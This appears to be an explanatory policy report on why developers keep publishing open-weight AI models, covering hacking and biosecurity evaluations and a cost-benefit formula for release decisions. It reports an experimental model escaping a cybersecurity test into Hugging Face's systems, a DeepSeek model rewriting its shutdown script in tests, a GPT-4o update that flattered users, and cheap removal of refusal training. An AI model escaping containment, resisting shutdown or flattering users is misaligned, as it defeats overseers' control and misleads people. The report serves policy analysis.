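# Why states and companies may keep releasing open-weight AI models past dangerous capability thresholds

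## Open weights and dangerous capability thresholds: the basic concepts

An open-weight model is an AI model that its developer puts online for anyone to download, run and change. Many of the best-known AI products instead run on the company's own servers, and the company sells access to them. Both kinds of model have become more capable, and some developers now test whether theirs could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. A company that sells access can still respond to a bad result after launch by adding a filter or withdrawing the model. Neither step works on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so the developer's main chance to limit misuse is when it decides whether to publish.

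### What weights are and what people can do with them

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers and a fairly short program that uses them. The numbers, called weights or parameters, determine how the model turns an input into an output, and training adjusts them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who has a copy of the trained weights has the product of that spending.

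A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through a service run by the developer or a licensed host, such as a chatbot or an API (an interface through which other programs send requests). Some services also let customers fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on their own examples, but the host keeps the model file and can watch what customers do.

Someone with the weights can run the model on a machine with no internet connection, study its internal computations, retrain it on any material, remove parts of it, merge it with another model and post the result for others, all without the developer seeing it. The model's size limits who can do this in practice. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, far too many for a home computer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk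 Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, therefore predicts that well-resourced groups will do most of the serious modification of frontier models, which are among the most capable in existence.

People often call these models "open source", which overstates how open they are. Open-source software comes with everything needed to inspect and rebuild it, under a licence that lets others reuse it freely. Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and training code, so nobody outside the company could rebuild the model from scratch. DeepSeek mostly uses the permissive MIT licence (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026), while Meta attached restrictions to its Llama models. Those restrictions may not stop anyone. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel,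 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users adapted Meta's models although the licence forbade it. The risk of misuse therefore depends on who can get the weights, whatever the licence permits.

### The main developers

Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla count cited by Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. Six developers matter most in this report.

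- DeepSeek makes the V4 series, and in December 2026 it also published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's chips, as TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported.
- Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models, some open and some closed.
- Moonshot AI, also Chinese, makes the Kimi models; its Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest open-weight model on most public benchmarks.
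- Z.ai, which grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes the GLM models, most recently GLM-5.3.
- Mistral is a French company whose current large open-weight model is Mistral Large 4.
- Amazon released the weights of Ergo, a model for software and office work, on 1 December 2026.

American laboratories that mostly sell closed models sometimes publish weights. OpenAI did so in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language model since 2019.

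### What open weights are good for

The simplest benefit of open weights is privacy, since a hospital that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send patient records to another company. Users also gain control. Amazon (2026) said it released Ergo because customers want to run models on their own hardware and adapt them with their own data. A customer with its own copy depends less on any single supplier. Groups that large companies neglect, such as speakers of minority languages, can adapt a model they could not afford to train.

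Open weights give researchers direct access to a model's parameters, which an API usually cannot. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, often needs this access. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, whose release let independent researchers run safety studies on a model near the frontier. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims against the model itself.

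Competition is another argument for open weights. Axios observed in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that closed developers will struggle to justify premium prices if businesses can get most of what they need from cheaper models under their own control. Some supporters are more concerned about concentrated power than about prices. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Hall interviewed, questions leaving the most powerful systems in the hands of a few companies.

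An incident in the summer of 2026 supports the argument that open weights help defenders. An experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. When Hugging Face investigated, the commercial American models it tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code, because their safety restrictions could not distinguish investigators from attackers. According to Hall, the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model instead. This is good evidence that restrictions can hamper defenders. But attackers can download the same model, so the incident does not show which side gains more overall. Tse and colleagues say this depends on whether defenders adapt faster than attackers pick up the new capability.

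Bengio and colleagues judge that the benefits of open-weight release may outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. The decision is harder for models with dangerous capabilities.

### Why nobody can take a release back

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them once people have downloaded them. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Hosting sites can stop many casual users by deleting a model's page, but anyone who kept a copy can post it again. The developer can also release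 a corrected version, but it helps only those who choose to install it.

The protections around a model are just as hard to keep in place. A safeguard is any measure that hinders misuse, and many safeguards sit outside the weights, such as filters that screen requests and answers, account monitoring, and bans for abusers. These run on the developer's servers, so people who download the weights don't get them. A developer can publish a filter along with the model, but the user can switch it off. Losing these safeguards can make a large difference. ChinaTechNews reported that in a November 2026 test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down in 40% of runs without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them.

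Trained refusals do travel with the weights, because developers instil them by further training, but further training can also remove them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects experiments that show this. One team undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for under $200 of computing. Another did similar damage with roughly a hundred training examples, and a third found that even training on harmless data can weaken refusals by accident. Closed models that users can fine-tune have the same weakness, although their hosts can watch for abuse and cut off access. Attackers don't all need the skill to remove refusals themselves, because they can download an altered model that one competent team has posted.

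Developers can protect a model more robustly by filtering dangerous material out of its training data, because the model cannot recall what it never learned. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this worked ten times better against hostile retraining than defences added afterwards. But a user can still supply the missing information, for instance by connecting the model to a search tool. Filtering also suits some subjects better than others. It has sharply reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, though one attempt on gpt-oss had little effect. Hacking looks harder to filter, because the knowledge needed to attack a system overlaps so much with the knowledge needed to protect it. Casper and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

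### What a dangerous capability threshold is

A dangerous capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer promises to add safeguards to a model or not release it. Developers usually set thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy on how they test for dangerous abilities and what they do if they find them. Chinese frameworks use red lines to mark unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines to give early warning.

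A policy that DeepSeek posted on 3 December 2026 covers the usual domains of dangerous capability. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, describes four of them and reports that the document was gone from DeepSeek's website by the next day. Cyberattack covers the ability to mount large-scale attacks. The chemical and biological domain concerns whether a model makes such weapons easier to design, obtain or use. Harmful manipulation means persuading or deceiving large populations or the people who make major decisions. The last domain is loss of control, which 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, describes as humans no longer being able to reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. It includes models that copy themselves, deceive people or seek power.

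Researchers disagree somewhat about whether loss of control belongs on a list of open-weight risks. Tse and colleagues leave it off theirs because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse, but they will add it if such evidence appears. Concordia AI's own shutdown test, which found a gap between 40% and 12%, looks like a first piece of that evidence.

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one. A closed model's developer can assess the whole service, including its filters, but an open-weight developer has to assess what a skilled and well-funded group could get out of the weights after retraining them, and assume that somebody will do it. Their threshold also depends on how well prepared society is. A model that finds software flaws does less damage where operators patch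 quickly, so the same release could be too risky one year and acceptable the next. This is sensible risk analysis, but it gives a developer who wants to publish plenty of room to argue that a release is acceptable.

### What stopping could mean

A developer that finds its new model has passed a dangerous capability threshold can refuse to publish the weights, keep the model closed and sell access, delay releasing the weights for some months, publish a weaker version, or give the model only to selected users. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists three responses in DeepSeek's policy: pausing the release, switching to another version of the model, and removing the dangerous capability. Alibaba and Tencent, another large Chinese technology company, have announced that they will reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models, according to 观察者网. This is an example of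 the weaker-version option, which works only to the extent that retraining the model does not restore the missing ability.

Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, citing the risk of misuse. It first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened an API, and published the full weights after finishing its safety evaluations. The delay gave defenders time to prepare, but the release was still permanent, so calling GLM-5.3 a case of restraint is ambiguous without specifying which part of the process is meant.

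Governments have not settled when a developer should do any of this. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and to act later. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) finds that official bodies recognise withholding a frontier model's weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it.

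### Marginal risk

Much of the argument over a release is about its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. If a criminal could already download an equally capable model, releasing another adds little risk, however alarming its test scores. Stoica similarly argues that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers will not keep similar abilities from malicious people elsewhere.

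The reasoning is sound but easy to abuse, because the result depends heavily on what the model is compared with. A closed model of equal ability is a poor baseline if its filters and account bans work, since a criminal cannot get the same help from it. Tse and colleagues complain that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

Small increases in danger also add up. Suppose ten developers release models in turn, each slightly more dangerous than the last. Each developer can truthfully say that its release added little, but the tenth model may be far more dangerous than anything available before the first. Bengio and colleagues warn of this build-up. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for judging the next, which makes the next one easier to defend.

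### Two simple answers

There are two opposing predictions about whether the developers of open-weight models, and the governments behind them, will stop publishing weights once the models can do serious harm. One is that they will never stop, because publishing brings them users and influence, and if one company holds back, a rival may publish instead. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 after testers had found that it would assist cyberattacks. The other prediction is that they will stop as soon as publishing is dangerous, because no company wants to cause a disaster and no government wants one at home. Alibaba kept its Qwen4-Max closed in November 2026, and a month later DeepSeek wrote down conditions under which it would withhold weights.

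## How close open-weight models are to dangerous capabilities

Both predictions are about what developers will do once their models can do serious harm, so it matters how close open-weight models already are to that point. The public evidence is best for hacking, where two governments have run the same tests on open and closed models. There is much less evidence for biological weapons, and even less for chemical weapons.

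### The British study of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its first comparison of open and closed models' hacking abilities in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April. For each, AISI looked for the closed model that performed about equally well and counted the months between the two release dates.

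The first half of the study used 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a finished program does. AISI graded them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone technical who knows little about security, 25 suit a professional with one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years and eight need more than ten. Every model got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models that were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

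The second half tested whole attacks, in which a model starts with a foothold in a simulated computer network and has to plan and carry out the rest by itself. The main simulation, The Last Ones, is a corporate network of about 20 machines with a 32-step route to the goal. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier.

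AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months. Its unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months.

The security company Irregular found the same weakness on long tasks. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) places GLM-5.2 close to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 in technical depth, but the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios, where those closed models did better. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, suspects that open-weight models generalise less well than their scores on short tasks imply. AISI more cautiously points out that a model may stall because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it struggles with long tasks of any kind, and the results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

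AISI also found that, at the developers' list prices, a full-length run on the simulated network cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 full-length attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, which partly makes up for unreliability, but only if the model sometimes succeeds and failed attempts do not alert anyone.

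### The joint test of Kimi K3

Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before its weights were public. They published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It tells the model about each flaw and scores how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which is running any code the attacker likes on the target, while the strongest models achieved it in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

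On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. Moonshot has since published the weights, as TechInformed reported.

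Kimi K3's compliance was not unusual. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, whose wording did not suggest a crime.

The testers switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure everything those models could do, but the public gets versions with the safeguards on. So the measured gap overstates the advantage a criminal would gain by choosing a closed model, and for some attacks an open-weight model may already be the most useful one a criminal can get.

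### Why estimates of the lag differ

Estimates of how far behind DeepSeek V4-Pro is range from about two months to eight. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the gap at 2.2 months, using a public index of general ability compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. On AISI's narrow hacking tasks, the gap is five months. CAISI put the model about eight months behind across five subjects, level with GPT-5.

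Much of the difference comes from whether the test questions are public. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4-Pro looked equal to closed models that were two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some that developers can't access, and V4-Pro did worse on those. *How far behind are open models?* found the same split across 17 benchmarks, with open models lagging by four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model towards public tests, sometimes without meaning to, because the questions end up in the training data. Private tests are therefore a better guide to how a model will do on problems it has not seen.

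The lag also depends on which capability is measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the research group's findings, gives an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026, but 6 to 7 months in hacking as of October. *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives a similar general lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June. Epoch's hacking figure is the relevant one for a threshold on cyberattacks.

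The Decoder suggests a reason that hacking lags behind other capabilities. American officials have accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. Anthropic's filters block advanced attack requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would get few examples of that skill. This explanation fits Kimi K3 reasonably well, but it is a guess. It also implies that the shortfall would last as long as the filters did, yet Z.ai's next model, released a month later, narrowed the gap in exploit development considerably.

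A simpler explanation is that the closed models jumped ahead. AISI's estimate of a 4-to-7-month lag matched GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro with closed models from before April 2026. That month, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest gains AISI had ever measured. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict how quickly open-weight models would make the same gains. Kimi K3's distance from the leaders in July and Epoch's longer lag in October would both be expected if open-weight developers were still catching up.

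### What weakens the hacking tests

Some flaws in the tests make open-weight models look weaker than they are. Getting the best performance out of a model requires choosing the right tools, instructions and surrounding software, which is called elicitation. AISI did no elicitation specifically for the open-weight models and says it probably underestimated them slightly. CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, although anyone can make one. The surrounding software can matter as much as the model. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test for one common type of website flaw in which GLM-5.2 scored 39%, ahead of two set-ups built on Claude at 37% and 28%. A purpose-built system from Semgrep, which ran the test, scored 53% to 61%, and a serious attacker would build something similar.

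Other flaws make every model look more dangerous than it is. The simulated networks have no defenders, no security software, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Their designers also built in a route to the goal. A real company's network may have no such route, or its staff may notice the intruder before it reaches the goal.

The test samples are also small. Only eight of AISI's 70 tasks are at the highest level. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is based only on ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in a single piece of software. The model completed its attack in one of ten runs, but by chance it could easily have succeeded in none or three. The ranking of the models is fairly secure because several testers agree on it, but estimates of the lag to the nearest month are less precise than they sound.

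### Have open models reached the level of April 2026?

The April models worried governments enough that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning in June. The alliance said AI was only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, Axios reported in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). According to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, open-weight models could soon gain similar abilities. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that they had already caught up. That was premature in June, when the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

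Counting from April, AISI's estimated lag of 4 to 7 months would put an equivalent open-weight model between August and November 2026. The older estimate of 6 to 10 months would put it between October 2026 and February 2027. The first serious candidate, GLM-5.3, came at the early end of AISI's range. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai announced the model in mid-August and published the weights after a two-week safety delay. Many more people can afford to run it than Kimi K3 because it has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many.

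eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's scores. The table sets them beside the two governments' figures for ExploitBench.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | closed | 40.7% | CAISI |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | closed | 57.2% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | open | 21.4% | CAISI |
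| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | open | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | open | 54.4% | Z.ai, in eWeek |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic's successor to Mythos Preview) | closed | 78.0% | Z.ai, in eWeek |

If these scores are comparable, GLM-5.3 passed GPT-5.5 and came within three points of Mythos Preview four months after April. The comparison is rough, because Z.ai ran its own version of the test on its own model, and even the two government reports give GLM-5.2 slightly different scores. But Z.ai's figure for Mythos 5 is close to the 76.2% the governments measured for the leading American models, which suggests its version was not much easier.

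GLM-5.3 did even better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, it scored 84.5%, slightly more than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's newer model, which both scored about 84%. In a six-hour test of building attacks, it completed 130 tasks, while Mythos 5 completed 247.

Results on long attacks are similar. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. *AISI Evaluates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it succeeded in two of ten runs. Three months later, Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten, but ten runs are too few to show whether the two models differ.

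The main evidence on the other side is Epoch's October estimate, which ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models in hacking and places it 6 to 7 months behind closed models. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so this puts it level with closed models from January or February, before the April jump. Epoch's index combines several tests, so it may be a fairer summary than ExploitBench alone.

Open-weight models had probably matched GPT-5.5 at some important hacking tasks by December 2026 and had come close to Mythos Preview at exploit development. It is unclear whether any of them equals either model at hacking overall, because neither government institute appears to have published a test of GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro as large as those it ran on the April models.

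Another result does not depend on comparing benchmarks. In October, researchers at Epoch gave GLM-5.3 Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out an attack for each of six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, that needed only one click from the victim. Firefox is well maintained and has hundreds of millions of users, and GLM-5.3 is free to download. By an ordinary reading of "serious harm", this capability is already close to the threshold, regardless of what closed models can do.

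### Biological and chemical weapons

The fullest public comparison for biology is in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives results for 13 open-weight models on written tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Reflection is an American developer that released Beam, its first open-weight model, in November 2026.

The models score higher than most specialists on written tests. On a test of 100 questions about laboratory work with human pathogens that could be used as weapons, a score of 31% beats the median expert, and the 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%. On 107 questions about practical virology, experts scored 21.1% and GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%. On a third test, which requires free-form answers to advanced research problems, a score of 14% beats the average biologist with a doctorate, and Kimi K3 scored 47.9%.

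The models also did two computer-based exercises in DNA design. Three models succeeded on every scored attempt at the first. The second tested whether a model could get a sequence past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Kimi K3 had the highest average score, 46.2%. Each exercise used only ten sequences, and nobody made any DNA.

Most of these models also answer questions they should refuse. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of SecureBio's 398 high-risk biological requests, Beam refused 64.6% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused 61.3%. None of the other ten models refused more than 35.9%. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biological questions more often than American models, but less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested.

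None of this shows that a model can help someone make a weapon. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that success on written or computer-based tasks may not predict success in laboratory work, which depends heavily on manual skill and on noticing what has gone wrong. A better test gives untrained people a model and measures how much of the laboratory work they can complete.

Reflection ran a small trial of that kind. Twenty people with no scientific background, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3, had five hours to write a plan for recreating a historical pandemic virus. An expert graded the plans. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. Beam users averaged 0.4 and Kimi users averaged 6.6, but a single Kimi user who scored 56 accounted for most of the difference.

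The trial is too weak to support Reflection's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help. It had no group working without AI, so it could not measure how much either model added, and nobody checked whether any of the plans would work. The person who scored 56 also deserves more attention than the median, because a biological attack needs only one capable person. Reflection is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

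Developers of open-weight models tend to assess their models' risks by comparing them with other open-weight models. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that its open-weight coding model did no better on biological and chemical tests than three similar models that anyone could already download, and concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add catastrophic risk. Reflection reasoned the same way about Beam. These are judgements of marginal risk, so they don't show how dangerous the models have become as a group.

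The point at which closed developers added safeguards offers a rough benchmark. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added them to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. The safety organisation SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biological and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. If the lag in biology is well under a year, the best open-weight models of late 2026 have passed the level at which closed developers added safeguards in 2025. However, nobody has measured that lag as carefully as AISI measured the lag in hacking, and AISI says its results do not carry over to other subjects.

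There is hardly any public evidence on whether open-weight models could help someone carry out a chemical attack. Reflection tested the models on 408 multiple-choice questions about chemistry relevant to chemical weapons, leaving out the most sensitive material. GLM-5.3 scored highest, at 78.2%, and the lowest score was 58.6%, compared with 25% for random guessing. These results show that the models know a good deal of chemistry, but they are little evidence of whether the models could help an attacker, because the report gives no expert score for comparison and describes no trial with human participants.

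## The decision to release, set out as a calculation

Developers have already published models that can do serious damage when used for hacking. A simple explanation is that the developer gets the gains from publishing while other people suffer most of the harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) expresses this idea as a formula. Putting numbers into the formula shows how much of the harm a developer would have to bear before it kept a model closed.

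### What the developer counts and what society counts

Commey starts with a developer that has already trained a model useful to both attackers and defenders. It can keep the model closed, give it to selected defenders for a while before publishing the weights, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with almost none. The value of each policy to the developer is

U = π − χJ

Here π is the developer's profit under that policy, and J is the harm society suffers under it, summed over the years with later harm counting for less. The share of harm borne, χ (chi), is the fraction of J that falls on the developer or that the developer takes into account for other reasons. It ranges from 0, for a developer that ignores harm to others, to 1, for one that treats all of it as its own.

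Lawsuits, lost customers and conscience can all raise χ, but it is probably well below 1 for most companies. Victims of a cyberattack would struggle to show which model the attacker used, and a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

The calculation for society includes all of J. It also adds benefits that the developer can't charge for, such as privacy and competition, and subtracts a one-off amount for losses that persist because nobody can recall the weights. A developer may therefore publish a model that society would be better off withholding. Commey points out that companies earning a lot from selling access may also keep a model closed even when publishing it would do more good than harm, because they gain nothing from the extra protection that defenders would get.

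Governments can also reward or punish a release. Commey's formula leaves this out, so the version below adds a term s for state reward, which is this report's own extension:

U = π + s − χJ

The term s covers subsidies, contracts and official favour, measured in the same units as profit. It is negative if the state penalises the release.

### A worked example

Suppose that publishing a model's weights earns its developer 100 and leads to harm of 1,000, while keeping the model closed earns 80 and leads to harm of 500. (These numbers are invented, and s is zero for now.) Publishing earns 20 more and causes 500 more harm, so the developer publishes if 500χ is less than 20, or χ is below 0.04. A developer that bears 3% of the harm counts the extra 500 as only 15, so it publishes. Society is then worse off unless publishing brings the public other benefits worth at least 480.

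The table changes one thing at a time.

| Situation | Gain if open | Gain if closed | Harm if open | Harm if closed | Developer publishes if χ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 80 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.04 |
| State pays 30 for publishing | 130 | 80 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.10 |
| Rival has already published an equivalent | 100 | 80 | 1,000 | 900 | 0.20 |
| Closed sales earn 130 | 100 | 130 | 1,000 | 500 | never publishes |

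A rival's release matters because J includes harm that people do with anyone's model. Once a rival has released, most of that harm happens even if this developer withholds, so the marginal risk of its own release is only 100. The limit on χ rises to 20/100, or 0.2. A developer that bears 10% of the harm would keep its model closed in the starting case but publish it after the rival's release. The rival's release probably also reduces what the developer can charge for closed access, since customers have a free alternative. If closed earnings fell from 80 to 60, the limit would rise again, to 0.4.

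When closed sales earn 130, the developer keeps the model closed even if χ is zero. A company that withholds its best model may therefore have no concern about misuse, so Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed is by itself weak evidence of caution. A state reward of 40 for publishing would exceed the lost sales by 10, and the developer would publish if χ were below 0.02.

### Whom withholding delays

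The example assumes a value for the harm a closed model prevents. The actual amount depends on who would have obtained a similar capability anyway. Withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get that capability, and Commey lists several other ways: stealing the weights, distilling a hosted model, buying access through intermediaries, developing a comparable model, or downloading a rival's.

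The calculation treats each group as finding an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year, so that its average wait is 1/λ years. The chance that it still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If the model is equally useful to everyone, this is also the amount of capability that publication adds to the group at that date, because publication makes no difference to people who already have an equivalent. The paper's illustrative rates give these results after one year:

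| Group | Rate λ | Average wait | Chance of having a substitute | Capability that publication adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | about 0 | very long | about 0% | nearly 1.0 |

Publication gives more to defenders than to sophisticated adversaries, who are more likely to have found another way to get the capability. Both gains shrink with time, to 0.25 for defenders and 0.15 for sophisticated adversaries after two years. But opportunistic attackers gain almost the whole capability, so the case for publishing depends heavily on how much damage they can do with it.

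Defenders can also easily lose their advantage over sophisticated adversaries. Commey gives an example in which adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries. Publication then adds 0.68 to the adversaries and 0.61 to the defenders. If defenders instead find 1.5 substitutes a year and adversaries find 0.2, publication adds 0.82 to the adversaries and 0.22 to the defenders.

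The zero rate for opportunists doesn't fit the market for open weights very well. The calculation assumes that each group finds substitutes independently, but a rival's release reaches every group at once, since amateurs and governments can download the weights on the same day. Where rivals publish often, opportunists have a real chance of getting a substitute, so one more release helps them less than the table suggests.

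### When publishing is better than keeping control

The faster sophisticated adversaries find substitutes, the less harm a closed model prevents. In a simplified version of the analysis there can be a threshold rate above which society does better if the developer publishes:

λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

ρ is the yearly discount rate, and θ is the fraction of the harm done by sophisticated adversaries that the other net benefits of publishing don't offset. Suppose these adversaries would do 100 units of harm if they had the model from the start, and publishing brings 50 units of other benefits after subtracting misuse by amateurs, so θ is 0.5. At the paper's discount rate of 0.35, the threshold is 0.35 a year, so publishing is better if adversaries would find a substitute in less than about three years on average. If the other benefits are only 10 units, θ is 0.9 and the threshold is 3.15 a year. Publishing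 is then better only if adversaries would find a substitute within about four months on average.

Sometimes no threshold exists, because the same choice is better however quickly adversaries find substitutes. Control is always better if amateur misuse and the harm from being unable to undo a release cancel out the other benefits entirely, and release is always better if the other benefits exceed all the harm adversaries could do. Fast substitution therefore cannot justify a release by itself.

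Commey also compared all four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was best for society in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These figures depend on which assumptions Commey considered, so they are not probabilities. Permanent control was best in 7.7% of cases under a narrow range of assumptions and in 32.3% under a wide one. The effect of amateur misuse is more informative. Permanent control was best in 2.5% of cases in the quarter with the least misuse and in 38.2% in the quarter with the most.

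Nobody has measured the inputs that matter most, including how soon each group finds a substitute and how many attackers would be able to act only if the model were released publicly. AISI's estimated lag of 4 to 7 months can't replace these measurements, because it is the time between the releases of comparable models, while the formula requires the time until a particular group has a copy it can use. A small hospital, for example, may still be unable to run a model the size of Kimi K3 long after anyone can download it. The analysis helps identify the assumptions behind a release decision, but it can't yet show which decision is right.

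### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can let selected defenders use a model before publishing it, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. This gives them an exclusive head start only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights become public. Commey calculates the chance of success as

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

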